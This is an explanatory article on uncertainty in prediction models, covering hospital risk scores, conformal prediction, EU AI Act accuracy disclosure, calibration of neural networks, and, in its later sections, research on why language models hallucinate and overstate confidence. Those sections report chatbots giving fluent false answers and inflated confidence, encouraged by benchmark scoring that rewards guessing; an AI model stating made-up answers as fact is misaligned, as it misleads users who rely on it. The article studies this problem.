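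Even a correct uncertainty estimate could fail the common test of whether it shrinks as the dataset grows. In one of Young's simulations, the true uncertainty rose from 0.0115 to 0.0145 nats as the number of cases increased from 2 to 32, with none of them from the region of interest.

### Ranges with a guarantee

*Conformal prediction* uses a model's past errors to build a range, or a set of options, that contains the true answer with a chosen frequency. It does not require the model's own probabilities to be accurate.

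Suppose the hospital has a model that predicts how many days a patient will stay after an operation, and wants a range that is right 90% of the time. It proceeds as follows:

1. Set aside 99 patients whom the developers did not use in training.
2. For each of them, calculate the distance between the predicted and the actual stay.
3. Sort the 99 errors from smallest to largest and take the 90th. Say it is three days.
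4. For a new patient, report the prediction plus or minus three days. A prediction of six days becomes "three to nine days".

The new patient's error is now one of a hundred. If the hundred patients are exchangeable, meaning that their order doesn't matter, her error is equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 100. The range contains her actual stay if her error is among the 90 smallest, so the chance of this is 90%, or possibly higher if some errors are equal. The hospital therefore uses the 90th smallest of the 99 earlier errors. With n earlier patients, it finds the rank to use by multiplying n + 1 by the coverage it wants and rounding up.

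This argument doesn't require the model to be accurate. A bad model makes large errors and so gets wide ranges, but those ranges contain the truth as often as a good model's do. Coverage of 90% is therefore no evidence that the model is good, and a reader also needs to look at the width of the ranges to judge it.

The same method works for yes-or-no predictions. The error is then one minus the probability that the model gave to what actually happened, and the hospital reports every answer whose error would be no larger than the 90th. For the original readmission model, a typical sample of 99 patients would give a cut-off of 0.6. The results for the thousand patients are then:

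| Score | Reported answer | Patients | Answer includes what happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | no | 600 | 570 (95%) |
| 20% | no | 300 | 240 (80%) |
| 60% | yes or no | 100 | 100 (100%) |
| All | | 1,000 | 910 (91%) |

The answers reach the coverage the hospital asked for, but only on average across all patients. The highest-risk patients are given the answer "yes or no", which can't be wrong, and this offsets the errors in the middle group, where the answer "no" is wrong for one patient in five. A nurse who reads "90% coverage" beside a middle-group patient's "no" would therefore think the chance of error is one in ten, half the actual rate.

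The hospital has only three groups, so it could fix this by using a separate set of past patients for each one, but it can't do the same for every individual. Rina Foygel Barber and colleagues, in work published in 2021, start from a known result. Suppose records are so detailed that no two patients match, and the hospital wants 90% coverage for each possible record, whatever the true pattern of outcomes. Any method that guarantees this for a quantity such as length of stay must give ranges that are infinitely wide on average. This is because the hospital has never seen another patient with exactly the same record as a new patient, and without further assumptions it can't rule out that her stay will be very different from those of similar patients.

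Barber and colleagues then considered a weaker requirement. Suppose the hospital wants 90% coverage in every group that contains at least a tenth of its patients, however the group is chosen. It can achieve this by giving every patient a 99% range, because if only 1% of all patients fall outside their ranges, they can make up at most 10% of any such group. But these ranges are very wide, and Barber and colleagues proved that no assumption-free method can do much better.

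A hospital that assumes similar patients have similar stays can come closer to individual coverage. It then has to defend that assumption, as it had to defend its choice of model.

The 90% is also an average over possible sets of 99 patients. A hospital that draws 99 easy cases will unknowingly get ranges that are too narrow. With 99 patients, the true coverage varies between sets with a standard deviation of about three percentage points, so coverage of 86% would not be very unusual. With 999 patients, the standard deviation falls to about one point.

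### When the patients change

Distribution shift can undermine each of these reports, though not always at the same time. Suppose the hospital's catchment area ages, so that the low-risk group shrinks from 600 patients to 300 and the middle group grows from 300 to 600. The return rate within each group stays the same. The original model is still perfectly calibrated, since 20% of the patients with a 20% score still return. But the conformal answers include what happened for only 86.5% of patients, because more patients belong to the badly covered group. The Brier score also rises, from 0.1005 to 0.1343, because more patients have outcomes that are hard to predict, although the model is no worse. Brier scores from two hospitals are hard to compare for this reason.

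Suppose instead that the groups keep their original sizes but a bad winter raises their return rates to 10%, 35% and 75%. The model still gives 5%, 20% and 60%, so the nurses can't tell from its output that the rates have risen. Its calibration error is now 0.09, and the coverage of the conformal answers drops to 83.5%.

Models often don't become less confident on unfamiliar cases, though in principle they could. *Epistemic Deep Learning* names this overconfidence as a major obstacle to using deep learning where safety matters. The hospital can keep comparing recent scores with outcomes, but it must wait 30 days to check a readmission prediction, and the Catalan prisons must wait five years to check their predictions. A calibration report always describes past cases. Adding a margin of error helps with chance variation, but the hospital calculates that margin from the same cases, so it doesn't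 allow for a change that nobody has seen yet.

### What European law requires

A hospital that buys a model must begin with whatever the seller discloses. For "high-risk" systems, the EU's AI Act requires the seller, which it calls the provider, to supply instructions to the organisation using the system. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 13*, these must state the accuracy that the provider found in testing and that users can expect, the metrics used, and any known or foreseeable circumstances that may affect accuracy. Those circumstances should include foreseeable kinds of distribution shift. "When appropriate", the instructions must also describe performance for particular groups of people. The European Commission's *Article 15* repeats the duty to declare accuracy levels and metrics.

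These duties do not apply yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), adopted in July, postponed them from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, such as credit scoring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws already cover, such as medical devices. Systems already on the market by the relevant date are generally exempt until their design changes significantly.

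The amendment did not change the wording of either disclosure duty, but it allowed the Commission to limit both duties for products whose own safety laws give equal or better protection. The Commission has until August 2027 to specify these products, so it is not yet clear how far the duties will apply to medical software.

Neither article expressly requires a provider to report the uncertainty of a single output. A hospital might argue that the Act implies this requirement, because Article 13 also requires systems to be transparent enough for users to interpret the output and use it appropriately. Users can't easily do that with a bare "no" if they don't know whether the risk behind it is 5% or 20%. But a provider could reply that a general accuracy figure and clear instructions are enough, and the text doesn't rule this out.

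The articles don't name a metric either. Technical standards may eventually name one, but the European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing updated in October 2026, reports that they have published one standard for high-risk systems, on quality management, and are still developing the rest. For now, the providers of the original and the overconfident readmission models could both declare an accuracy of 87%, and a hospital comparing those figures would have no reason to prefer either model.

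## How labels and single figures hide uncertainty

The 87% accuracy that both providers could declare is an average, and it doesn't fit any of the hospital's patients. The labels are right for 95% of patients with a 5% score, 80% of those with a 20% score and 60% of those with a 60% score. A nurse deciding whether to believe a "yes" needs the 60% figure, but she can't work it out from the average. Other uncertainty disappears earlier, between the model's calculation and the nurse's screen.

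### Labels and risk bands

With the 50% cut-off, "yes" is wrong for 40 of 100 patients and "no" is wrong for 90 of 900, or 10%. But none of those 900 patients has a score of 10%, because the "no" group consists of patients scored at 5% and patients scored at 20%.

This loss matters when the hospital wants to use the prediction for something new. Suppose it has the staff to phone 400 patients. With the scores, it can call everyone scored at 60% or 20% and reach 120 of the 150 patients who will return. With only the labels, it can call the 100 patients marked "yes" and 300 of the others at random, and reach about 90.

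The cut-off also reflects a judgement, hidden from the nurse, about how bad each kind of error is. A cut-off of 50% gives the fewest wrong labels, but it suits the hospital only if a missed return and an unnecessary call are equally bad.

Risk bands, such as "low", "medium" and "high" or the risk levels of RisCanvi in Catalonia, can keep more of the score but have similar problems. If the medium band runs from 10% to 30%, a patient at 29% is in the same band as one at 11% but not one at 31%. People may also merge the bands. The ProPublica figure that Wortman Vaughan and Wallach cite counts defendants with "medium or high" risk together, so it doesn't show how many were labelled "high".

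The names of the bands don't indicate any particular probability either. Pate, Emsley and colleagues explain in *The uncertainty with using risk prediction models for individual decision making* (2019) that British guidelines then set the threshold for prescribing statins at a 10% risk of cardiovascular disease over ten years. A patient just above that threshold might be told she is at "high risk", although about nine in ten such patients would not develop the disease within ten years.

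### A figure without a range

A band at least looks approximate, whereas "24%" looks exact. Riley, Collins and colleagues (2025), in *Uncertainty of risk estimates from clinical prediction models*, report that most clinical models give a single figure with no range. They show what this can hide by using *bootstrapping*, which works as follows:

1. Draw patients at random from the training data, allowing repeats, until the new sample is as large as the original.
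2. Train a new model on this sample and record its prediction for the patient of interest.
3. Repeat this many times, and report the range that contains the middle 95% of the predictions.

Riley and colleagues repeated this 10,000 times for two models that predict death within 30 days of a heart attack. They trained one on data from 40,830 patients and the other on data from only 500, of whom 35 had died. The model trained on 500 patients gave one patient a 24% risk, but the estimates for that patient ranged from about 8% to 58%. A doctor who saw only "24%" could not tell how little data it was based on.

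The range shows how much the figure depends on which patients happened to be in the training data. It does not account for biased records or for changes in the patient population since the data were collected.

Accounting for this uncertainty can also change the single figure. In another of Riley and colleagues' examples, a man would choose a biopsy if his risk of prostate cancer were at least 5%. The fitted model estimated his risk at 5.1%, but the average over the bootstrap models was 4.7%, so he would decline the biopsy if given the average. Riley and colleagues prefer the average because it accounts for the uncertainty in the model. Whichever figure is used, he would probably want to know that the estimate is close to his 5% threshold.

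### One model's answer

Bootstrapping keeps the same list of risk factors each time, so it doesn't show how a different list would change the predictions. Pate and colleagues tested the effect of changing the list, using the records of 3.8 million patients in England. They started with the risk factors in QRISK2, which British doctors used to decide who should get statins, and added others in stages. Women whose risk was between 9% and 10% in the first model mostly had risks between 4.4% and 16.3% in the last one. Across the whole population, the choice of model could change whether 3.8 million people qualified for statins.

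The models scored almost the same on the usual performance measures. Harrell's C, for example, was between 0.86 and 0.87 for every model. It is roughly the chance that, of two patients, the one with the higher predicted risk falls ill first.

But there are grounds for choosing between these models. The biggest cause of the differences was that cardiovascular disease had been falling by about 4% a year, and only the later models allowed for this. A model that doesn't allow for the fall will probably overstate the risk of today's patients. Harrell's C is poor at detecting this error because it measures only how well a model ranks patients by risk.

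In other cases there is no such reason to prefer one model. *Using predictive multiplicity to measure individual performance within the AI Act* trained 500 models of similar accuracy on the reoffending data that ProPublica had made famous. For 48% of the people, the models did not all give the same label. A court that used only one of the models would still see a definite label for each of these people. The paper argues that the AI Act's references to accuracy for "specific persons" support telling institutions about such conflicts, though it accepts that the Act doesn't explain how to choose those persons.

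### How a score becomes inflated

Even when an institution displays the full score, that score may be too high. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017) found that the neural networks of the time were more accurate than older ones but much more overconfident. On a collection of small photographs in 100 categories, a network with 110 layers had a calibration error of 16.5%, compared with 4.9% for an older design with five layers.

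Their explanation starts from the training loss, which is minus the logarithm of the probability that the network gives to the correct answer. Once a large network classifies nearly all its training images correctly, it can reduce this loss further by becoming more confident. Raising a correct answer's probability from 90% to 99% cuts the loss from 0.105 to 0.010. The added confidence does no harm on the training images, where the answers are right, but the network is then just as confident about new images, some of which it gets wrong.

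In one training run by Guo and colleagues, the probabilities for new images got worse while the share of wrong labels fell from 29% to 27%. A developer who checked only accuracy would therefore have had reason to continue training. Guo and colleagues do not claim to have proved the cause.

They also found a simple fix, called *temperature scaling*. A network gives each category a raw score, then converts these scores into probabilities. Temperature scaling divides all the raw scores by the same number, the temperature, before this conversion. A temperature above 1 makes the probabilities less extreme. With two categories whose raw scores differ by 4, the leading one gets a probability of 98%. A temperature of 2 lowers this to 88%. The categories stay in the same order, so the labels don't change. Fitting the temperature to held-out images reduced the 110-layer network's calibration error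 to 1.3%.

Later measurements show that neural networks are not always overconfident. *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2021) found that most image classifiers were only slightly overconfident on familiar kinds of data. *Beyond Overconfidence* (Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner, 2025) found that several newer ones were underconfident. *When does distribution shift break graph neural networks calibration?* (2026) notes that neural networks that process data about linked items, such as the members of a social network, are often underconfident too.

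Unfamiliar data tend to raise confidence relative to accuracy. The newer classifiers that Hekler and colleagues tested were underconfident on clear images, and this rise partly cancelled the underconfidence, so their calibration improved as the images became more distorted. Temperature scaling corrected one model's underconfidence on clear images but increased its calibration error by 0.034 on the most distorted ones. When Hekler and colleagues distorted medical photographs of skin lesions, however, the newer models' calibration got worse as accuracy fell, as it had with older models.

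Miscalibration can still be severe. Lehmann, Gawlikowski and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Accuracy*, tested 16 image models on classifying satellite pictures. On clear pictures, accuracy averaged 84% and calibration errors were typically 0.03 to 0.04. Under the heaviest simulated cloud, accuracy averaged 15% and calibration errors ranged from 0.32 to 0.82, almost entirely because the models were overconfident. Low accuracy is expected when cloud hides the picture, but the models should have become much less confident. Neither temperature scaling nor averaging five models solved this. A third method roughly halved the calibration error under severe cloud but tripled it on clear pictures.

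Good calibration on clear pictures was almost useless for predicting which model would be best calibrated under simulated clouds. Real clouds may affect the models differently.

### Uncertainty that no score contains

Even a score that accurately reflects a model's uncertainty would leave out the chance that its builders made a mistake. *Toward a Taxonomy of Trust for Probabilistic Machine Learning* (Broderick, Gelman and colleagues, 2021) divides the work into four steps at which trust can fail: turning a real-world goal into a goal for the available data, turning that into a mathematical problem, choosing an algorithm to solve it, and writing the code.

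The hospital wants to protect patients from harm after they leave, but its records may show only who came back to the same hospital. Its statisticians might assume that living alone adds the same risk at every age. Their algorithm might stop before it finds the best fit, and their code might read a missing age as zero. A score of 20% depends on all these steps, but it doesn't include the probability that any of them is wrong.

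Some choices are hard to recognise as choices. Broderick and colleagues describe an analysis of small loans in seven developing countries, for which researchers had to decide, for example, whether a Mexican family's goats were consumption or investment. They estimated the average effect of the loans, which can be positive even if only a few borrowers benefit and others are harmed. The estimate was also sensitive to removing less than 1% of the data.

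Their other case is the forecast of the 2020 American presidential election that Gelman helped to build for *The Economist*. It combined state and national polls with economic data and past results. The team had to specify how polling errors in different states were related, which the most confident forecasters of 2016 had misjudged. Fifty states make 1,225 pairs, and there have been far too few elections to estimate all those relationships from data, so the team had to rely on strong assumptions.

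In June 2020, months before the election, the forecast gave Joe Biden more than a 90% chance of winning, which seemed too high to the forecasters themselves. They refitted the model, leaving out one state's polls at a time, and ran further simulations. They found bugs in the code and faults in their assumptions about the states. Outside readers, who could download the data and code, also found problems. After a couple of weeks of testing, the team released a revised model, and *The Economist* published a correction.

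Biden won, and the popular and electoral vote margins fell inside the model's 90% ranges. The model predicted the correct winner in 48 states. But the polls were off by about 2.5% in the two main parties' vote share, and Biden did worse than forecast in almost every state. The model had allowed for a shared polling error but could not predict its direction.

The correction is more instructive than the result, because nothing in the original 90% figure revealed the bugs. The forecasters looked for them because the figure conflicted with their sense of how open the race was, so a bug that produced a more plausible number might have gone unnoticed. Another of their checks depended less on such impressions. They chose values for the model's settings, simulated polls from them, and tested whether the program could recover those values. This can expose faulty code or a faulty algorithm, but not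 a wrong model, because the simulated polls follow the model's assumptions.

### When a simple output is reasonable

A nurse's screen can't show all of this, and there are good reasons to show very little. Pate and colleagues describe risk models as a quick and simple way to guide treatment, and a fixed threshold keeps them quick and simple. A label also makes duties clear. If the rule is to telephone every patient marked "yes", the nurse knows what to do, and her manager can check that she did it.

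More detail can also confuse patients. A doctor who tells someone that 30 of 100 similar patients die within five years has already conveyed that nobody knows which 30. Riley and colleagues accept that a range around the 30 will often be an unnecessary complication, and they don't recommend showing it to every patient by default. Some patients may find it distressing, and others may decide it wouldn't affect their choice.

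But a simple output is safe only if the hospital has dealt with the uncertainty beforehand. It has to choose a cut-off that suits the action, compare the scores with recent outcomes, and decide what staff should do about close cases. It should also keep the scores and their ranges available to staff, because nobody can recover a score from a label. The nurses with time for 400 calls would need the scores even if "yes" and "no" had been enough until then.

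### Checks that expose hidden uncertainty

A developer can retrain a model with a different random seed and see whose predictions change. Miller and Blume (2026), in *Diagnostics for Individual-Level Prediction Instability in Machine Learning for Healthcare*, did this 100 times with two neural networks, each trained on the same 500 simulated patients. Each network's accuracy hardly changed, but for patients whose true risk was between 40% and 50%, the middle 95% of the predictions covered about 11 percentage points for the smaller network and 14 for the larger one.

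Miller and Blume also measure how often two retrained models give the same patient different labels. Labels can stay the same even when the scores behind them vary. In real data on heart attacks, where the cut-off was about 7%, the networks' predictions for high-risk patients varied a lot but mostly stayed above the cut-off, so someone who checked only the labels would have missed the variation.

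Changing only the seed reveals just part of the uncertainty. When Miller and Blume drew a new sample of 500 patients each time, the ranges grew to 39 and 49 points. A standard logistic regression gave identical predictions for every seed, but its range was 26 points with new samples. *Using predictive multiplicity to measure individual performance within the AI Act* likewise found that training models on one fixed dataset missed many conflicts, and bootstrapping the data revealed most of them. Calibration can depend on the seed too. In *MVC-Bench* (2026), a test of medical models that handle images and text, calibration error varied about ten times as much between seeds for one model as for another, though each was run with only three seeds.

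Another check is to change the input slightly. If a trivial change in a patient's record turns "no" into "yes", the label deserves little weight. Banerjee and colleagues combine this with retraining. They make small changes to a model's internal representation of a case and measure how much the predictions of several retrained models move. They also consider how far the average prediction is from the cut-off. Unstable cases go to a human expert. Compared with checking a single model, this method let far fewer wrong predictions through unreviewed, but it sent moderately more cases to the experts.

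Comparing error rates by group can reveal some mistakes that all the models share. Among patients with a 20% score, the label "no" is wrong for half of those who live alone but only 5% of the others. Retraining would not reveal this if the records leave out who lives alone. The ranges can also be wider for some groups than for others. Riley and colleagues cite a model of cancer patients' need for acute care whose predictions were more uncertain for Black patients than for others. A hospital can make such comparisons only for groups that it records, so it has to ask patients whether they live alone.

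## Why language models sound surer than they are

A chatbot usually answers a question with a fluent sentence and no score for the user to check, whereas a nurse who sees only "no" can ask for the score behind it. In November 2025, Kalai and colleagues asked three chatbots what "PGGB" stands for. ChatGPT's main suggestion was "Polynomial Gaussian Gradient Bandwidth", Claude named an investment fund, and DeepSeek offered "Perfect Guard Group Buy". All three were wrong, and none replied that it didn't know.

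Researchers call a plausible falsehood that a language model states as fact a *hallucination*. Telling the model not to guess doesn't always prevent one. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) describes asking the model DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday and telling it to reply only if it knew. On three attempts it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, none of which is in autumn, when Kalai was born.

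### How imitating text produces falsehoods

In *pretraining*, the first stage of training, a language model learns to give texts probabilities that match a huge collection of human writing. Kalai and colleagues prove that this leads the model to generate falsehoods even if the collection contains none.

The proof compares writing a text with judging whether a text is valid. Divide all plausible texts into a set V of valid ones and a set E of errors. Then build a test in which half the items are valid texts, drawn as often as they occur in human writing, and half are errors picked at random. Any language model can take this test. It labels a text "valid" if it gives that text a probability above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of errors, and "invalid" otherwise. If the model mislabels a share m of the test, the share of errors in the text it generates is at least

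2m − |V|/|E| − δ

The factor of two comes from the two ways a model can fail the test. First, it can label an error "valid". That error makes up only 1/(2|E|) of the test, but the model generates it with a probability above 1/|E|, which is more than twice as much. Second, it can label valid texts "invalid". Suppose those texts make up a share q of human writing, and so q/2 of the test. A model that imitates human writing well gives the texts it labels "invalid" a total probability of about q. Very little of this can go to valid texts, because there are at most |V| of them and each gets at most 1/|E|, so the rest goes to errors.

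The term δ measures the gap between the total probability the model gives to the texts it labels "valid" and those texts' actual share of human writing. Pretraining tends to keep this gap small, because a model with a large gap could reduce its training loss just by rescaling its probabilities.

Suppose the training text never mentions Ana's birthday and the model has no other information about it, so it gives each of 365 dates a probability of 1/365. This is below 1/364, so it labels every date "invalid". It labels the 364 wrong dates correctly but mislabels the true one, which makes up half the test, so m is 50%. The formula gives an error rate of at least 1 − 1/364, or 99.7%. The model's actual error rate is 364/365, which is also 99.7%.

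Kalai and colleagues estimate how often such questions will come up using a method that goes back to Alan Turing. The share of a sample made up of things that appear exactly once is a good estimate of the chance that the next thing will be new. If 20% of the birthday facts in the training text appear only once, then about 20% of new birthday questions will concern people whose birthdays the text never mentions, so a pretrained model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. The facts that appear once serve to estimate how many others are missing, and are not necessarily the ones the model gets wrong.

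The exact bound is lower because it subtracts correction terms, which shrink as the training data grow. With 100 million training examples, the 20% becomes about 18%, and with one million it falls below 8%.

All of this is learning error under the earlier decomposition, because Ana's birthday is a fixed fact and a model trained on it could repeat it.

### What the proof assumes

The birthday result applies to *arbitrary facts*, where every possible answer is equally likely and no other fact helps to predict the right one. It also assumes that users' questions come from the same distribution as the training examples, that each fact can appear in only one form, and that the training text is free of errors. Kalai and colleagues argue that relaxing these last three assumptions would probably raise the error rate. The rate could be lower for facts that aren't arbitrary, since a model can often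 guess somebody's nationality from a name.

Language models rarely get capital cities wrong, probably because texts mention them so often. But models also invent references to books and articles, even though other texts tend to mention real ones repeatedly. Kalai and colleagues suggest that these errors occur because the model represents the facts badly. Their example is the language models of the 1980s, which chose each word from the previous two. After "out of", such a model had no information about whether the sentence had begun with "she" or "he", so it had to choose wrongly between "her mind" and "his mind" at least half the time. Modern models have a similar weakness in counting letters, because they process text in chunks rather than letter by letter. DeepSeek-V3 gave the number of Ds in "DEEPSEEK", which has one, as two or three in each of ten trials.

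The most important assumption is that δ is small. A model that answers every question with "I don't know" never states a falsehood. The bound allows this because the model uses those words far more often than people do, which makes δ large. The theorem therefore shows only that a model has to hallucinate if it imitates human writing well. This is also why adding more admissions of ignorance to the training text would not be enough, since the model would learn to admit ignorance only as often as the text contains such admissions. Kalai and colleagues call a small δ a weak form of calibration, but it concerns the probabilities of texts, so a model can have a small δ and still state 95% confidence in answers that are mostly wrong.

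### Why guessing wins

After pretraining, developers train a model further to make its answers more useful and accurate. This removes many hallucinations, but Kalai and colleagues argue that the usual way of scoring models hinders this by rewarding guesses. Most benchmarks give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or for "I don't know". A random guess at a birthday has a 1 in 365 chance of earning the point, while answering "I don't know" has none. Under this scoring, some guess always has a higher expected score than abstaining.

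"Why Language Models Hallucinate" examined ten benchmarks that feature on influential leaderboards. Only one, WildBench, gives any credit for admitting uncertainty. It grades replies to real users from 1 to 10, but under its instructions "I don't know" may still score lower than an answer judged fair despite containing hallucinations.

OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) compares two of the company's models on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions:

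| Model | No answer | Right | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-5-thinking-mini | 52% | 22% | 26% |
| o4-mini | 1% | 24% | 75% |

The older model, o4-mini, scores higher on accuracy than gpt-5-thinking-mini even though it gives almost three times as many wrong answers. Of the questions each model answered, o4-mini got about 24% right and the more cautious gpt-5-thinking-mini about 46%, so even gpt-5-thinking-mini was wrong more often than right.

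When Kalai and colleagues ran the comparison themselves, GPT-5-mini left 63.2% of the questions unanswered and got 20.8% wrong, while o4-mini left 2.6% unanswered and got 76.8% wrong. They then told both models to guess if unsure, because only right answers would earn credit. GPT-5-mini then left 1.5% unanswered. It got 21.8% right, slightly more than o4-mini's 20.2%, but its errors rose to 76.7%. The two models could answer about the same number of questions correctly, and the large initial difference in their error rates came from how often they abstained.

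### When an answer is worth giving

A penalty for wrong answers changes the incentive. Suppose a right answer earns one point, an abstention earns nothing and a wrong answer costs L points. A model whose answer has a probability p of being right can expect this many points from giving it:

p − (1 − p)L

This is better than the zero points for abstaining when p(1 + L) is greater than L, which means

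p > L/(1 + L)

If wrong answers carry no penalty, a model should always guess. With a penalty of one point, it should answer only if it is more than 50% likely to be right. Penalties of three and nine points raise that threshold to 75% and 90%. With a one-point penalty, gpt-5-thinking-mini would score −4 points per hundred questions on SimpleQA and o4-mini would score −51, so both would do better by answering nothing.

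Penalties for wrong answers are common in human exams, and researchers have long used them for models too. Kalai and colleagues add that the question should state the penalty, so that a model can adjust how cautiously it answers. The right penalty depends on the use, since inventing the meaning of an acronym does less harm than inventing the weight limit of a lift.

In February 2026 they tested this on four leading models of the time, using a simple method for reducing hallucinations. The model answers each question twice, checks whether its answers are consistent, and abstains if they are not. The table gives average scores on SimpleQA.

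| Model | Accuracy, no penalty stated | Same, with the check | Score with a stated penalty of 1 | Same, with the check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.71 | 0.61 | 0.46 | 0.55 |
| GPT-5 | 0.49 | 0.42 | 0.18 | 0.30 |
| Grok 4 | 0.49 | 0.36 | 0.22 | 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.37 | 0.34 | 0.14 | 0.17 |

The check cut Gemini 3 Pro's wrong answers from about 28% to 9% of the questions, but it lowers every model's accuracy, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would reject it. When the question stated a penalty, the check improved every score. Stating the penalty also helped without the check. GPT-5 scored 0.18 when told about the penalty and would have scored 0.05 under the same penalty if it had not been told.

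The models still answered too often. When the stated penalty was three or nine, all four scored below zero without the check, so they would have scored higher by replying "I don't know" every time.

This is good evidence that accuracy scores discourage a useful fix. It is weaker evidence that the scores are why hallucinations persist, because nobody in the study trained a model under both kinds of scoring and compared the results. Other factors also make chatbots more likely to answer. The Decoder reports that in tests by NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sources, ten leading chatbots declined to answer 31% of prompts in August 2024 and none a year later. Over the same period, the share of replies with false information rose from 18% to 35%. The report links the change to the arrival of live web search, which let the chatbots repeat what they found online, whether or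 not it was true.

Kalai and colleagues accept that real users rarely state a penalty, so a benchmark that always states one doesn't resemble ordinary use.

### Asking for abstention in the prompt

Users who want fewer errors can add instructions to their questions. Zong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *I-CALM*, compared ways of doing this on PopQA, a benchmark that includes many questions about obscure facts. Their own method asks the model for its confidence, gives it some principles about honesty and humility, and announces payoffs of 1 point for a right answer, −1 for a wrong one and 0.4 for abstaining. Answering then scores better on average than abstaining when p − (1 − p) is greater than 0.4, where p is the probability of being right, so the model should answer when it is more than 70% likely to be right.

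After each abstention, they made the model guess anyway. This showed whether it had abstained on the questions it would have got wrong. The results for GPT-5 mini were:

| Instruction | Questions answered | Wrong among those answered | Correct answers kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 97% | 53% | 99% |
| Say "I don't know" if uncertain | 29% | 22% | 47% |
| I-CALM | 56% | 36% | 81% |

The simple instruction produced the lowest error rate, but it also suppressed more than half of the answers that would have been right. With this instruction, Llama-3-8B, a small open model, answered only 0.2% of the questions. I-CALM better balanced avoiding errors with keeping right answers, though GPT-5 mini did not follow the announced payoffs exactly. If it had, it would have answered only when more than 70% likely to be right, and fewer than 30% of its answers would have been wrong. For GPT-5 mini, keeping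 only the answers with the highest stated confidence worked slightly better than I-CALM at the same number of answers, but I-CALM did better on the other two models.

### Whether hallucination is inherent

Kalai and colleagues attribute hallucination to training objectives and evaluation incentives rather than to an inherent deficiency of language models. OpenAI likewise argues that accuracy will never reach 100%, because some real questions cannot be answered, but that hallucinations are not inevitable, because a model can decline to answer. Three of the paper's four authors worked at OpenAI when they wrote the first version, and the company has an obvious interest in this conclusion.

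The argument is sound but incomplete, since a model can lack an answer without stating a false one. OpenAI adds that a small model can identify its limits more easily than a large one. A model with no ability in Māori can decline every question in Māori, whereas one with some ability has to determine which questions it can handle. But a model can avoid every falsehood by declining every question, so the important issue is how many questions it can answer without ever being wrong.

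*Hallucination, Abstention, and Computable Inseparability* (Imamura, 2026) applies a classical result from the theory of computation to this issue. In one version of the result, a hypothetical system is asked questions of the form "Does this program print 'yes' when it runs on its own code?" and always replies "yes", "no" or "I don't know". Suppose it answers correctly about every program that prints either "yes" or "no", and may abstain about all the others, including those that run forever.

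Suppose a program P takes the code of any program and asks the system whether that program prints "yes" when run on its own code. P prints "no" if the system replies "yes", and prints "yes" if the system replies "no" or "I don't know". If we run P on its own code, a reply of "yes" makes P print "no", and a reply of "no" makes P print "yes", so either reply is false. If the system abstains, P prints "yes", so the system has failed to answer a question it was supposed to cover. Therefore no system that runs on a computer can answer every such question correctly, and one that never makes a false statement must sometimes abstain on a question that has a definite answer.

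Imamura gives a similar example from mathematics. No computer system that always replies can answer "yes" to every statement provable in ordinary arithmetic and "no" to every disprovable one, even if it may abstain on the rest. A program that searched for a proof and a disproof at the same time would eventually settle every statement that has one or the other, but it would search forever on statements that have neither. A system that always replies must therefore sometimes stop searching too early.

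This result is compatible with Kalai and colleagues' claim that a model can avoid falsehoods by abstaining. Imamura shows that in some subjects, any system that avoids falsehoods must leave unanswered some questions that have answers. The result concerns the worst case and doesn't measure how often chatbots err. It also doesn't apply to every subject. A known procedure settles every question in arithmetic with addition alone, and a finite list could hold everyone's birthday.

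For most everyday questions, the obstacle is more practical. A model that abstains when its chance of being right is below a threshold needs a good estimate of that chance.

### Where stated confidence comes from

Most users can't see the probabilities that a model gives to possible next words, as a developer can, but they can ask a chatbot how sure it is. *Language Is an Insufficient Substrate for Quantitative Reasoning* (2026) points out that the reply is more generated text. Human writing contains many examples of people expressing confidence, but it rarely records how often they were right.

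*Different Facets of Verbalised Overconfidence* (2026) distinguishes three ways a model can express uncertainty: hedging words such as "probably", abstention, and a numerical confidence level. The numbers tend to be high. In *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*, Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026) sampled ten responses to each question from three open models. Fewer than 5% of the responses stated a confidence below 50%, and the same few high values dominated even when the answers were wrong.

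Stated confidence that is too high can still be useful if right answers get higher numbers than wrong ones. *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models* (Meyer, Rossi and colleagues, 2026) tested two models from different families on 100 trivia questions. A randomly chosen right answer had a higher stated confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one about 94% to 96% of the time. Agreement among three additional answers was a weaker guide, at 77% to 79%. These figures are rough because the models made only nine and eight errors. Rewording the request for confidence without changing its meaning also moved the stated confidence of 4% to 9% of answers across an 80% cut-off.

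### Parts of a model that raise its confidence

In *Wired for Overconfidence*, Zhao, He and colleagues (2026) looked inside two small models, Qwen2.5-3B and Llama-3.2-3B, for the source of their inflated confidence. Each model answered a factual question and then rated its confidence from 0 to 99. For each wrong answer, the researchers substituted the correct one in the conversation, kept everything else the same, and measured how the model's preference for high ratings changed. They concentrated on cases where this preference dropped sharply, meaning the model was far more confident in its wrong answer than in the correct one.

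They then traced which parts of the network caused the difference. About 3,000 connections, fewer than 0.6% of the total, were enough to reproduce at least 70% of the preference for high numbers. Removing those connections eliminated 74% to 79% of that preference. Most of the important components were in the middle and later layers, and they were largely the same across different sets of questions. In control tests, these components responded to whatever answer the model had given, largely regardless of whether it was correct.

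Zhao and colleagues reduced the confidence by partly cancelling the activity of ten of these components, which lowered Llama's calibration error on PopQA from 0.57 to 0.02. A slightly gentler correction had a higher calibration error, 0.06, but a better Brier score, 0.146 instead of 0.161. The stronger correction therefore seems to have brought the model's confidence down to its average accuracy while losing some information about which answers were right. The hospital model that gave every patient a 15% risk had the same fault.

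The improvement was also smaller on MMLU, a multiple-choice test, where the best corrections removed 33% of Qwen's calibration error and 57% of Llama's. Zhao and colleagues found similar components in a Qwen model with seven billion parameters, about twice the size of the first two, but much larger models might work differently.

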